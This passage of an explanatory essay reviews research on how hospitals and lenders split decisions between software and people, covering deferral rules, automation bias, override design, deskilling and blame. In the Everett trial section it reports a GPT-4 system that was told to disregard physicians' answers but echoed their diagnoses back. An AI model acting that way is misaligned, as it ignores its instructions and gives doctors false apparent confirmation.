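A confidence threshold doesn't account for how well the person would do. Suppose the software has an 80 per cent chance of being right about one scan, and the radiologist has a 75 per cent chance. On another scan, the software's chance is 92 per cent and the radiologist's is 99 per cent. With a threshold of 90 per cent, the radiologist reads the first scan and the software reads the second, so each scan goes to the one less likely to be right.

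Learning to defer tries to avoid this by training the deferral rule on the person's record as well as the machine's. Madras and colleagues introduced the method in *Predict Responsibly* (2017). Their system was more accurate than one trained without regard to the decision-maker, whatever share of cases it passed on, because it could adapt to her strengths and weaknesses. Mozannar and Sontag, in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020), showed how to train the classifier and the deferral rule together from a sample of the expert's decisions. A program that sorts scans into "cancer" and "clear", for example, gets a third possible answer, "ask the expert", and training penalises that answer on scans the expert got wrong.

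Deferring a decision corrects an error only when the machine is wrong and the second decider is right, which limits the possible gain. *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (2026) measured this for a small language model that passed its least confident answers to a larger one. The small model was wrong and the larger one right on only 37 of 1,218 questions, while the reverse was true on 100. A perfect rule for choosing which questions to pass on would have raised accuracy by about three percentage points, and passing on every question would have lowered it by about five. A learned rule was not detectably better than a simple confidence threshold, because it had so few useful examples to learn from. Both deciders were models, but the same limit applies when the second one is a person.

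The learned rule also needs a long record of the person's decisions. A hospital has no such record for a newly hired radiologist, and an experienced radiologist's record may no longer reflect their performance if they improve or tire. It makes sense to start with a confidence threshold and switch to a learned rule only if the learned rule does better on the hospital's own cases.

### How people behave when the machine defers

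Researchers often evaluate deferral by combining separate records of what people and a machine decided. This assumes that people decide a deferred case as they would without the machine. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption with 259 clinicians, who chose treatments for written cases of sudden breathing failure. Each patient could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease, any combination of these or none, and each condition had its own treatment.

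The clinicians first decided three cases without AI and then six with it. Half of them saw all of the AI's predictions. The other half saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of predictions that were likely to mislead them. For the conditions where the AI's prediction was wrong or withheld, the results were:

| | Correct treatment decisions | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments given |
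|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| Seeing the AI's predictions | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| Told that the AI defers | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Deferral removed the extra unneeded treatments, but clinicians still missed more needed treatments than without AI. They may have taken the message to mean there was nothing to find, although they had ticked a box confirming that it didn't mean this. The fall in accuracy from 62 to 55 per cent could be due to chance, but the rise in missed treatments is statistically significant. The order of the cases may have contributed, since those without AI always came first. Clinicians who had used decision-support software before missed only slightly more treatments under deferral, which suggests that practice might help, but they also differed from the others in age and profession.

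A deferral rule also affects people through the mix of cases it sends them. In *Too Much of the Same*, Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) tested three deferral methods on a set of chest X-rays. When set to defer 10 per cent of all scans, the methods deferred between 38 and 48 per cent of the rare class. This is reasonable, since rare conditions are harder for software to identify, but it can leave the reviewer with a disproportionate share of rare cases.

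To see whether that matters, Pesenti and colleagues asked 226 people to classify 150 deferred pictures of galaxies as smooth or non-smooth. Participants classified 72 per cent of the smooth galaxies correctly when half of the pictures were smooth, but only 62 per cent when nine in ten were. They may have expected a more even mix and begun to doubt themselves after giving the same answer many times in a row. In the lopsided groups, the longer a run had lasted, the more likely people were to be wrong when they changed their answer. Telling reviewers what mix to expect might prevent these errors, but the study did not test that. Professionals may also be less easily misled than volunteers who have just learned the task.

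In the 10,000-case example, radiologists err on 12 per cent of doubtful scans. If working through a queue of deferred scans raised that rate to 16 per cent, the 2,000 reviews would achieve nothing. The hospital therefore has to measure the error rate of radiologists who know that the software has deferred to them and who see the real mix of cases.

### Two independent judgements and a tiebreaker

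Deferral depends on the machine identifying cases where its answer is doubtful, but its disagreement with a person can also reveal them. In a hybrid confirmation tree, one person and the machine judge every case separately. If they agree, their answer stands; otherwise, a second person breaks the tie.

Suppose, using invented figures, that each person is right 80 per cent of the time, the machine is right 85 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent. The final answer can be right in three ways:

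| What happens | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| The first person and the machine are both right | 0.80 × 0.85 = 68.0% |
| Only the first person is right, and the tiebreaker agrees with her | 0.80 × 0.15 × 0.80 = 9.6% |
| Only the machine is right, and the tiebreaker agrees with it | 0.20 × 0.85 × 0.80 = 13.6% |
| Total | 91.2% |

The tree is right more often than either the person or the machine alone, and it needs a tiebreaker in 29 per cent of cases. But if people are right 80 per cent of the time, the tree loses its advantage over the machine once the machine is right more than about 94 per cent of the time, because the tiebreakers then reject too many of the machine's right answers.

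*The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) compared the tree with a majority vote of three people, using six sets of recorded decisions on subjects such as skin cancer and deepfake videos. The tree was up to 10 percentage points more accurate and needed 28 to 44 per cent fewer human judgements.

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) then compared the tree with the more common arrangement, in which a person sees the machine's advice and decides. The comparison used ten datasets containing over 41,000 human decisions. The tree was more accurate in all ten, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, and by 4.45 points in the pooled data. It used an average of 1.20 to 1.49 people per case, depending on the dataset. About a third of cases needed a tiebreaker, so avoiding each error took roughly seven extra judgements.

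The gain came from cases where the machine was right. When the first person disagreed with a correct machine, the tiebreaker sided with the machine 71 per cent of the time, while people who received the same advice directly changed their minds only 34 per cent of the time. But when the machine was wrong, tiebreakers rejected its answer in only 47 per cent of disagreements, compared with 80 per cent for advised people. The tree did better overall because the machines were right 77 per cent of the time. By these figures, it would lose its advantage if accepting a machine's error did about three times as much harm as overruling a correct answer.

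Berger and colleagues calculated these results by pairing decisions that people had already made, so no tiebreaker knew they were breaking a tie. A doctor who knows that a colleague and the software disagree may decide differently, as clinicians did when they knew the AI had deferred. A hospital could avoid this by mixing disputed scans with ordinary ones without saying which are which.

The tree doesn't save labour compared with one person deciding everything, since somebody still judges every case. A hospital could use it only for the 2,000 doubtful scans. If everyone's errors were independent, this would cut the errors on those scans from 240 to about 96 and require about 480 extra reviews. But if tiebreakers did no better than those in *Beyond AI advice*, about 246 errors would remain, and the extra reviews would be wasted. The hospital should find out how often its tiebreakers are right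 on disputed scans before it pays for the extra reviews. It may also get better results by using its best radiologists as tiebreakers, because they would see only the disputed scans.

### How a split goes wrong

Confidence scores can be wrong without anyone noticing, because nobody reviews the cases that the software keeps. Suppose the software errs on 3 per cent of the 8,000 confident scans, not 1 per cent. It then makes 240 errors on them instead of 80, and the total under the split is 480, though the hospital still believes it is 320. To detect such a difference, radiologists have to read a random sample of the confident scans as well. A sample of 800 would contain about 8 errors at the lower rate and 24 at the higher one.

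The way the software measures confidence can also greatly affect how many staff are needed. *Careful Judge* (2026) reports a test of a method with a target error rate of 2.5 per cent. Changing the confidence measure changed the share of cases sent to people by 28 percentage points, but the error rate by only half a point. A hospital should compare several measures before it hires staff to review those cases.

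*Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) proposes setting the threshold from expert evaluations of the AI's answers. The rule automates as much work as possible while keeping the error rate among released answers below a chosen limit. A low limit requires experts to check many answers, since even 300 answers with no errors can't rule out an error rate of 1 per cent.

Some cases are hard for both people and software. If the software and the radiologists are each right about only 60 per cent of a certain kind of scan, sending those scans to a radiologist adds work without reducing errors. The hospital can recognise such scans because radiologists are no more accurate on them than the software would have been, and often disagree with one another. Another test would probably help the patient more than a radiologist's review.

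A threshold that worked last year may also fail when the cases change. A recession might double the number of doubtful loan applications, and so the number sent to loan officers, even if the software is as accurate as ever on each kind of application. The longer queue makes this easy to notice. But if the software assigns high confidence to unfamiliar cases, the share it defers may not change at all, and only checking a recent sample of the cases it decided itself will reveal the problem.

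Finally, managers may set the threshold to match the number of staff. Many deferral systems let the user fix the share of cases to automate, which encourages this. If the hospital has time for only 1,000 reviews, the software handles 1,000 of the doubtful scans and makes about 40 more errors on them than radiologists would. If managers instead have spare radiologists review 1,000 of the scans the software is confident about, the hospital makes about 60 more errors.

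A threshold that moves whenever the rota changes is a sign of this problem. Because labour costs money, a hospital may decide that preventing 40 errors does not justify hiring another radiologist, but it should make that decision openly. It can check the threshold by having radiologists and the software both read a sample of scans that score just above and just below it. If the radiologists do better on the scans just above, the hospital can compare the cost of the software's extra errors with the cost of more reviews.

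## Designing review and override that work

Once a hospital has decided which scans go to a radiologist, it has to give her a real chance to improve on the software's answers. Her review is useful only if she has information the software lacks or is better at some of the cases it gets wrong. She also needs enough time to look, the authority to change the answer, and no reason to fear the consequences of changing it. A hospital can promise all of this in its policy and still fail to provide it, but its records usually contain signs of the failure.

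### What a useful reviewer needs

A radiologist may know that a patient had surgery last year, which explains a shadow that the software marks as a tumour. If she sees only the image that the software has already analysed, her overrides will be little better than chance unless she reads some images better than it does. Suppose the software chooses between "cancer" and "clear" and is right 90 per cent of the time. Someone who overrode it at random would correct an error in 10 per cent of overrides. A reviewer who does so in 15 per cent is doing little better, and her other overrides replace right answers with wrong ones. If her written reasons never mention anything the software didn't already have, she probably has no extra information.

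When reviewers lack time, many reviews last only a few seconds, and overrides become rarer as the queue grows. Counting reviewers' mistakes may not reveal the effect of time pressure. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images, first by themselves and then with an AI's estimate. In 38 of 560 AI-supported assessments, or about 7 per cent, the expert's first estimate was on the correct side of a 25 per cent threshold, but a wrong AI estimate led them to change it to the other side. This happened about as often with time pressure as without it, but under pressure the experts' answers seemed to end up further from the truth. The numbers are small and the comparison is only descriptive, but a hospital could notice such an effect by recording the size of its reviewers' errors as well as the number.

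Software can also increase the time a good review takes. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which physicians made better decisions about patient care with GPT-4 but needed longer to make them. If a hospital shortens appointments because its doctors have AI, they may not have enough time to use it well.

A reviewer lacks authority if her objections don't change anything. For example, a loan officer might need a manager's signature for each override, and the manager might seldom sign. The records would then contain objections that didn't change the decision, overrides that somebody else reversed, or overrides that came after the lender had paid out the money. If the officer objects to 50 decisions and only five change, a log of final decisions makes it look as if she objected to only five. The lender should log her objections as well.

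Penalties for overriding are often informal. An officer who can agree with one click but must write a page to disagree has a reason to agree. The same is true if her manager ranks staff by how many applications they finish. It is a warning sign if override rates drop soon after a new ranking or form is introduced, or if reviewers catch errors in an anonymous test but let similar ones through in their daily work. Penalties can also encourage too many overrides, for example if a hospital investigates radiologists only for accepting the software's errors and never for overruling its correct answers.

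According to *A mão que sabia ver e desaprendeu* (2026), a column in the newspaper GZH, a February 2026 resolution by Brazil's federal medical council leaves the final decision with the doctor, forbids punishing doctors for refusing an algorithm's advice, and bars institutions from setting targets that override clinical judgement. The column objects that the right to disagree with a machine doesn't give doctors the skill to do it well. A hospital that follows the resolution still has to check whether its doctors' overrides are sound.

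### Who should look first

A radiologist can read a scan before she sees the software's answer, see the answer first, or see both at the same time. If she reads the scan first, she can compare her own opinion with the software's, but she may be reluctant to change her mind. If she sees the answer first, it can direct her to something she would have missed, or lead her to believe something false. Xu's team at Columbia DBMI found that physicians deferred especially strongly to a language model's explanations when the explanations came first. But clinicians in Liu and colleagues' review gained more when they saw the case and the AI's output together.

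*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared two of these orders directly. Seventy US physicians, nearly all in internal medicine, had an hour to work through up to six written cases. A group of 27 saw a customised GPT-4's analysis before giving their own. The other 43 answered first, using ordinary references, and then pasted their answers into the system along with the case. The system could also summarise where its analysis and the physician's agreed and disagreed, criticise each diagnosis and discuss the case. Graders marked each answer out of 19 for its diagnoses, evidence and proposed next steps, without knowing who had written it.

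| | Cases | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians with conventional resources | 146 | 75% |
| Physicians first, then AI | 146 | 82% |
| AI first, then physicians | 108 | 85% |
| AI alone | 30 | 90% |

The percentages are average marks, not shares of correct diagnoses. Both orders led to higher marks than conventional resources, and neither differed significantly from the AI alone. But the trial had only 30 answers from the AI alone, so it could easily have missed a difference of several points. The AI's score is also uncertain, since Everett and colleagues give 90 per cent in their abstract and 87 per cent in their detailed results.

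The trial was designed to detect a ten-point gap between physicians who saw the AI's analysis first and those who saw it second, so the three-point gap it found could be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps alone, those who saw the analysis first scored 8.9 points higher, a gap less likely to be due to chance. The scores for conventional resources came from the second group's answers before it consulted the AI, so some of that group's seven-point improvement may have come from looking at the case twice. Consulting the AI also made some answers worse. The group's scores on the diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12.

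The written cases already contained the history, examination and test results that a doctor normally has to collect, and language models often learn from cases in this format. Everett and colleagues call their study exploratory. They didn't plant errors, so the trial can't show which order helps doctors catch more of the software's mistakes.

The version where the physician went first had a defect. The AI's instructions were to disregard the physician's answer, but in a sample of 58 cases, its list of diagnoses contained all three of the physician's own 48 per cent of the time when it had received them, compared with 3 per cent when it hadn't. A doctor who gets her own list back may take it for independent confirmation. A hospital can prevent this by sending the software only the case and hiding its answer until the doctor has recorded hers.

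The better order also depends on how accurate the software is. Suppose, using invented figures, that radiologists who see the software's answer first keep 97 per cent of its right answers and correct 30 per cent of its wrong ones. If they read the image first, they keep 93 per cent of the right answers and correct 55 per cent of the wrong ones.

| Software's accuracy | Team's accuracy, software first | Team's accuracy, radiologist first |
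|---|---|---|
| 80% | 83.6% | 85.4% |
| 90% | 90.3% | 89.2% |

The two orders are equally accurate when the software is right about 86 per cent of the time. Above that, reading first is worthwhile only if the errors it prevents are more harmful than the ones it causes, or if the hospital wants its radiologists to keep their skill at reading scans unaided. Reading first may also take longer. Physicians in Everett and colleagues' trial took an average of 688 seconds per case when they went first and 631 when the AI did, though this difference could be due to chance.

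### Training, explanations and nudges

Training can teach people the task itself. He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Tool and Tutor?*, gave 336 second-year medical students in China a lecture on lung disease and a 25-minute workshop on diagnosing it. Half of the students saw an AI's annotations on the ten practice cases in the workshop. All of them then judged whether the nodules in 30 chest scans were cancerous, and half had the AI's help with this. For the students who had its help, the retention and correction rates were:

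| | Right answers kept | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary workshop | 77.2% | 66.7% |
| Workshop with AI annotations | 84.5% | 65.5% |

The annotated workshop helped students recognise the AI's good advice, but they became no better, and not noticeably worse, at catching its errors. Students who worked without AI after the annotated workshop were more accurate than those from the ordinary workshop, but they missed more cancers. The students had almost no experience of reading scans, so these results may not apply to radiologists.

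Less evidence supports courses about the weaknesses of AI. The physicians in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* had taken one and still scored lower when some of the AI's recommendations were wrong. The trial had no untrained group for comparison, so the course may have helped a little.

In Xu and colleagues' melanoma experiment, written explanations made the AI's wrong answers more convincing. Jabbour and colleagues, in an experiment summarised by *AI Consilium*, found that visual explanations didn't stop a biased AI from reducing clinicians' accuracy. Citations have a similar problem. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered medical questions first alone and then with a language model's answer and its sources, and their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per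 cent. When they thought at least one source supported the model's answer, they adopted correct advice 77 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent otherwise, but they resisted wrong advice only 35 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent otherwise.

The physicians themselves judged whether a source supported the answer, so some may have said it did because the answer had already convinced them. A hospital could test this by adding and removing citations at random. Until then, it shouldn't count a citation as a safeguard unless somebody has checked that the source is sound and applies to the patient.

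Showing a reviewer the machine's confidence lets her spend her time on the doubtful answers, but she may approve a mistake that the machine made with 99 per cent confidence. Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant benefit from displaying confidence, so it is probably more useful for deciding which cases the machine should pass to a person.

Designers can also make people think before they can rely on the machine. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, called this cognitive forcing. In their experiment, some of the 199 participants had to commit to an answer before seeing the AI's, some had to wait for its advice, and some had to ask for it. These designs reduced over-reliance compared with showing the advice with an explanation. But participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most, and people who enjoy demanding thinking benefited more than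 others.

This is a reason to try forced commitment, but the AI can still mislead people who commit first. The experts in *Stuck on Suggestions* had already given their own estimate, yet the AI moved them to the wrong side of the threshold 38 times and to the right side only 29 times. A hospital that forces its doctors to commit should also expect complaints, and some doctors may type any answer just to see the AI's.

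A nudge is a smaller change to what people see that they are free to ignore. Qazi, Ali and colleagues tested one in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, posted in June 2026. Seventy-two physicians with training in AI each assessed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. Both groups faced the errors, unlike in the 2025 trial of planted errors, and only one group received the nudge.

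The nudge showed physicians how accurate ChatGPT had been on a standard test and gave each recommendation an accuracy rating and a red, orange or green light. Each rating was the average of those given by three language models from different families. Physicians who received the nudge scored 7.6 percentage points higher overall than those who saw the recommendations alone (95 per cent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

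That result averages the cases with wrong advice and the cases with correct advice, and the abstract doesn't give a separate figure for either. The main hypothesis in Qazi and colleagues' 2025 protocol was about the cases with errors, but a hospital needs both results. The nudge could have raised scores by 15.2 points on the three cases with wrong advice and had no effect on the three with correct advice. It could also have raised scores by 20 points on the cases with wrong advice and lowered them by 4.8 on the others, because a red light on good advice can make a doctor reject it. Both possibilities give an average gain of 7.6 points when the software is wrong half the time, as in the trial. If it were wrong one time in ten, the second would give an average loss of about 2.3 points.

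Besides reminding physicians to be careful, the lights in effect gave them a second opinion from three other models, so the improvement may depend on how well those models detect errors. A real error, unlike a planted one, might come from a misleading case that all of the models get wrong, and it would then get a green light. A group that saw only the test result would also help, because this trial can't show which half of the nudge worked.

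### Deskilling

Bainbridge's warning about unused skills applies to doctors too, and researchers now call the loss deskilling. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) looked for deskilling at four centres in Poland that had begun using AI to mark possible growths on the screen during colonoscopies. They studied 19 doctors who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They measured the adenoma detection rate, which is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into bowel cancer.

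The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before AI was introduced with those done without it in the three months after. Doctors found an adenoma in 226 of 795 examinations before (28.4 per cent) and in 145 of 648 afterwards (22.4 per cent). A drop this large would be unlikely to happen by chance. Centrum.cz's *Lékaři s AI přehlédli 22 % nádorových lézí*, a Czech news report, points out that the rate fell from above to below the 25 per cent that the European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy treats as the minimum for acceptable quality.

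The study doesn't prove AI caused the drop, because the researchers compared different patients at different times and had no group of doctors who never used AI. Rosenbluth reports in *¿La IA hace que los médicos se vuelvan peores?* that the doctors did about twice as many colonoscopies after the AI arrived, so they may have paid less attention to each one. The later patients could also have had fewer adenomas. Romańczyk, one of the researchers, said his team couldn't tell whether doctors saw less without AI or did the examination differently.

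The results with AI switched on add to the doubt. Centrum.cz's *Lékaři po používání AI přehlíželi o 20 % více nádorů* reports that doctors using AI found an adenoma in 25.3 per cent of examinations, more than on days without AI but less than before AI was introduced. A heavier workload or a change in the patients would lower the rates both with and without AI. Deskilling could too, but only if the doctors' loss of skill over three months outweighed the help they got from AI. A trial could separate these explanations by withholding AI from some doctors at the same centres. If the detection rate of those doctors also fell by three points, only half of the six-point drop would be due to AI.

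Later evidence hasn't settled the matter. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, a prospective trial in Norway, describes evidence on whether doctors gain or lose skill as scarce, and notes that recent studies of ordinary practice have questioned how much the software improves detection. We also don't know whether the Polish doctors regained their skills, because a change in the mix of patients complicated any follow-up. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) reports a survey of US health workers in which 77 per cent of physicians worried about losing skills through over-reliance on AI, but this doesn't show that they have lost any.

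People may also fail to learn a skill in the first place. Centrum.cz describes a study of 52 software developers by the AI company Anthropic. Those who let AI write their code scored 17 percentage points lower on a test of understanding than those who worked without it. Developers who asked the AI questions and used it to understand the code did better. A trainee endoscopist who has always had coloured boxes on the screen may have a similar gap in her skills, and she has no earlier test results to compare with her current performance.

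Robert Wachter, who chairs the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, asked Rosenbluth whether deskilling matters, since new technologies have often made old skills unnecessary. Omer Ahmad, a gastroenterologist who wrote an editorial on the Polish study, replied that AI is different because people must supervise it for years as conditions change. Ahmad's answer is convincing when doctors have to check the software or work when it is unavailable. If they do neither, a hospital may reasonably let the skill lapse.

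A hospital that needs to keep the skill has several options:

| Option | Example of the cost |
|---|---|
| Work without AI on one day in five | At the Polish detection rates, about 6 more patients per 1,000 whose adenomas go unnoticed |
| Record an answer before seeing the AI's | At one extra minute each, 167 hours per 10,000 scans |
| Practise on old cases with known answers | At two hours a month each, 480 hours a year for 20 radiologists |
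| Keep a few specialists who work without AI | Worse results for their patients if the AI helps, and too few people if it fails everywhere |

The first figure assumes that AI caused the whole difference between days with and without it. Having doctors record their own answer before seeing the software's gives them practice on every case, but this is difficult during a colonoscopy because the software marks growths as the camera moves. Practicing on old cases puts no patient at risk and lets the hospital choose rare diseases and cases that the software gets wrong, but it can't fully replace practice in handling the instrument. Pilots also get special training to maintain their skills alongside the autopilot, and airlines pay for the hours. Whichever option a hospital chooses, it should test its doctors without AI once or twice a year, starting before the software arrives so that it has a baseline.

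### Taking over, vetoing, stopping and appealing

"Human override" can refer to four different powers, which need different amounts of time.

| Power | What the person does | Suitable time scale |
|---|---|---|
| Taking over | Does the task in place of the machine | Minutes, or less if she has been following closely |
| Vetoing | Blocks one decision before it takes effect | Minutes to days |
| Stopping | Puts the machine into a safe state | Seconds for a person, less for an automatic stop |
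| Appealing | Asks somebody to reverse a decision already made | Days to months |

An override can prevent harm only if

**time to notice + time to understand + time to decide + time to act < time until the harm**

Suppose a nurse needs 5 seconds to notice that a pump is giving too much of a drug, 20 to understand why, 10 to decide what to do and 5 to do it, for a total of 40 seconds. If the dose becomes dangerous after 30 seconds, the pump needs an automatic limit. But if a pharmacy takes half an hour to prepare the drug, a pharmacist has plenty of time to veto the order.

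Taking over requires the most understanding of the situation, so a driver who has been looking away is a poor backup for a car. Stopping requires less, but the system needs a safe state to stop in. A conveyor belt can stop safely and a stock exchange can halt trading, but an aircraft can't stop in the air. A stop button also doesn't help if the person won't notice the danger in time, so the fastest systems should stop themselves and let a person decide when to restart.

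If a reviewer can veto an automated decision, the designer has to choose what happens when she doesn't respond. If the decision goes ahead after an hour, a busy reviewer will approve everything in her queue without seeing it. If it waits until she approves it, she can delay urgent treatment. The decision should wait when a delay does less harm than a mistake. For an antibiotic in an emergency, a delay may be worse, so the order could go ahead at once and a pharmacist could check it within the hour.

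Appeals suit decisions that can be reversed, such as a refused loan, but they work only if the person affected knows about the decision and has a reason to complain. Applicants who were wrongly approved will not appeal, so a lender that learns about errors only from appeals will see only wrongful refusals and may loosen its rules too far. It therefore needs to check a sample of approvals as well.

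### What to log

For every review, the hospital should record the machine's answer, the reviewer's final answer, and how long the review took. If the reviewer gave an initial answer before seeing the machine's, the hospital should record that too. It can then learn most of what it needs to know from four measures: the override rate, the share of overrides that improved the result, the share of planted errors that reviewers corrected, and the time per review.

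The override rate, like the agreement rate, means little by itself. Suppose two departments each review 1,000 scans that software has labelled "cancer" or "clear", and radiologists in both override 2 per cent of the labels.

| | Good machine, attentive reviewers | Weaker machine, absent reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Software's errors before review | 20 | 100 |
| Overrides | 20 | 20 |
| Overrides that improved the result | 16 (80%) | 10 (50%) |
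| Overrides that spoiled a right answer | 4 | 10 |
| Errors after review | 8 | 100 |
| Planted errors corrected | 40 of 50 (80%) | 5 of 50 (10%) |
| Median time per review | 3 minutes | 8 seconds |

Reviewers in the first department rarely override the software because they have little to correct. Reviewers in the second let through 90 of the software's 100 errors. They correct the other 10 but also change 10 right answers to wrong ones, so the total number of errors stays the same. If a manager set a target override rate of 5 per cent for both departments, the first would get worse, because its reviewers would have to overrule at least 30 right answers to reach the target.

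It may take time to find out whether an override improved the result. For a scan, a biopsy can show whether the reviewer or the machine was right. When there is no later result to check, as with a refused loan, independent experts can judge a sample of cases without knowing which answer came from the machine. The sample should include cases in which the reviewer agreed with the machine, because a log of overrides leaves out the errors the reviewer accepted.

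Success rates based on only a few overrides are also uncertain. If 16 of 20 overrides were improvements, the reviewers' long-run rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 56 to 94 per cent. The hospital should wait for more overrides before it rewards or retrains anyone, and it should review results by department before it reviews them by individual.

Time per review is the easiest measure to collect and to misread. A radiologist may need only eight seconds for an obvious scan, and another scan may stay open for ten minutes because she left her desk. The hospital can compare how long she spends on planted errors she catches with how long she spends on those she misses. If she misses them after four seconds and catches them after two minutes, she probably needs a shorter queue. If she also misses them after two minutes, more time is unlikely to help, and she may need better information or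 more practice.

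## Settling who answers for a mistake

Suppose software misses a cancer on a scan, a radiologist approves its reading after four seconds, and the patient sues. The hospital says the radiologist had the final say. She replies that 300 more scans were waiting and that nobody could have found the tumour in the time she had. Once a patient has been harmed, everyone involved has money or a career at stake when they describe how much control she had. The hospital, the software's maker and the radiologists should therefore agree who answers for which errors before anyone uses the software.

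The agreement can also affect how many errors happen. Suppose a software fault in a self-driving car will cause ten crashes that cost $50,000 each, and the maker could fix it for $200,000. If the maker has to pay for all the crashes, fixing the fault saves it $300,000. But if the car has a manual mode, and courts or insurers put 70 per cent of the cost on drivers who failed to take over, the maker pays only $150,000 for the crashes and saves $50,000 by leaving the fault in place. The drivers pay the other $350,000, although they can't repair the software.

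A maker could therefore add an override partly to shift liability, even if few owners could use it in time. The shift of blame that Arnestad and colleagues found gives makers an incentive to do this, but it doesn't show that any particular maker has done so.

### How people divide blame between a person and a machine

In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020) described crashes in which a car killed a pedestrian. Each car had a main driver and a second driver who monitored the first and could step in. Either driver could be a person or a machine. Participants rated, from 0 to 100, how much each driver was to blame and how much each had caused the death.

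In some crashes, only one driver made a mistake. The main driver was on a safe course, but the second driver intervened and steered into the pedestrian. Participants rated the driver who intervened about 60 points higher than the main driver, and it made little difference whether the driver who intervened was a person or a machine.

In other crashes, both made a mistake. The main driver was heading for the pedestrian, and the second driver failed to step in. Participants then blamed the person more than the machine, but the size of the gap varied greatly between studies:

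| What participants read | Participants | Extra blame for the person |
|---|---|---|
| Short description | 786 | 16.9 points |
| Short description, second study | 382 | 17.5 |
| Short description of a choice between hitting one pedestrian and hitting five | 389 | 3.6 |
| Realistic news article | 375 | 10.7 |
| Realistic news article, representative US sample | 2,000 | 2.6 |

Awad and colleagues worry that juries would be too lenient with car makers and suggest that federal safety standards may be needed. The representative sample most resembles a jury pool, but it supports this worry least, since a gap of 2.6 points might change few verdicts.

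In another, more troubling result, participants gave a fully automated car and its maker an average rating of 75.6, but only 59.5 when the car also had a human backup driver who failed to step in, even though the machine made the same mistake in both cases. The representative study didn't include a fully automated car, so we don't know whether a backup driver would reduce the general public's blame of the maker as much.

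Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025), in *Who's to Blame?*, found no such favour towards machines. Their 628 participants read about people and machines that acted independently in driving, medicine and war. Participants blamed whichever had violated a norm, and blamed machines as much as people. Higher expectations of people who are supposed to supervise machines might explain part of the difference from Awad and colleagues' results. They can't explain all of it, because Awad and colleagues also found extra blame for people when the machine was the supervisor.

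People may also take more responsibility when they work with a machine. In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) ran four studies in which 1,801 participants read about a two-member team that processed loan applications for a bank. An audit found that the team had made a mistake, but not which member had made it. Participants then divided 100 points of responsibility between the two members.

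When participants imagined being on a team that had discriminated against applicants, they gave themselves 48 points if their partner was an AI and 41 if it was a human colleague. When they judged another employee whose team had falsified clients' financial information, they gave the employee about 65 points with an AI partner and 51 with a human one. They also thought the AI had less freedom to decide than the human partner, and this difference statistically accounted for a little under half of the effect in that study.

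These participants had to divide all the responsibility between the two team members, so they couldn't blame the bank for its procedures or the vendor for its software. They also risked nothing by accepting responsibility, whereas a loan officer facing dismissal might accept less.

*In the loop, out of sync* (2026) asked 780 participants about a case in which a hospital's AI system wrongly gave a patient low priority and the patient died. Participants rated the responsibility of the AI, the nurse who operated it, the IT staff who designed it and the board that commissioned it. They held the nurse about equally responsible whether she had to approve every decision or only had to intervene when necessary. A hospital that moves its nurses from approving the AI's decisions to monitoring them may therefore give the nurses much less control without reducing the blame they face.

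The second experiment varied whether the system responded to the considerations that matter in triage, and whether anyone involved understood its limits. When these conditions were missing, participants held the IT staff and the board more responsible, but their judgment of the nurse's responsibility hardly changed. A hospital's admission that it bought a bad system may therefore do little to reduce the blame placed on the nurse.

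People can still be blamed for a mistake when they have no control at all. *Not in Control, but Liable?* (Zhai, Wang and Liu, 2024) reports seven experiments, with 2,668 participants, that compared people riding in driverless cars with a passenger in an ordinary taxi. None of these riders controlled the vehicle, but participants held those in driverless cars more responsible when it injured a pedestrian. This was apparently because participants expected those riders to foresee what might happen if they used such a car.

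All of these studies measure opinions about invented accidents. They can help a hospital predict how its patients or managers will react, but they don't show who deserves the blame or who is legally liable.

### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish applies the term to people who take the blame when an automated system fails, although they had limited control over it. Blaming them protects the system's reputation and the organisations responsible for it.

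One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which flew from Rio de Janeiro for Paris in 2009. Ice blocked the sensors that measured the aircraft's speed, and the autopilot disconnected. One of the pilots pulled the nose up until the wings lost lift, and about four minutes later the aircraft crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board.

Elish argues that automation helped cause the pilots' mistakes, which many accounts of the crash focused on. The pilots had little practice flying by hand at that altitude, and they had to take over just as their instruments became unreliable, which is the situation Bainbridge had warned about. The stall warning also stopped when the measured speed became very low, and could return when a pilot correctly lowered the nose.

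The idea of a moral crumple zone helps explain why blame can fall on the last person at the controls when design and training also contributed, but it doesn't prove that the person was blameless. Other crews had lost their speed readings in a similar way and kept control of their aircraft, so recovery was possible. Elish chose her cases to illustrate the idea, so they can't show how often people take blame they don't deserve. A system can also put its operator in this position without anyone intending it.

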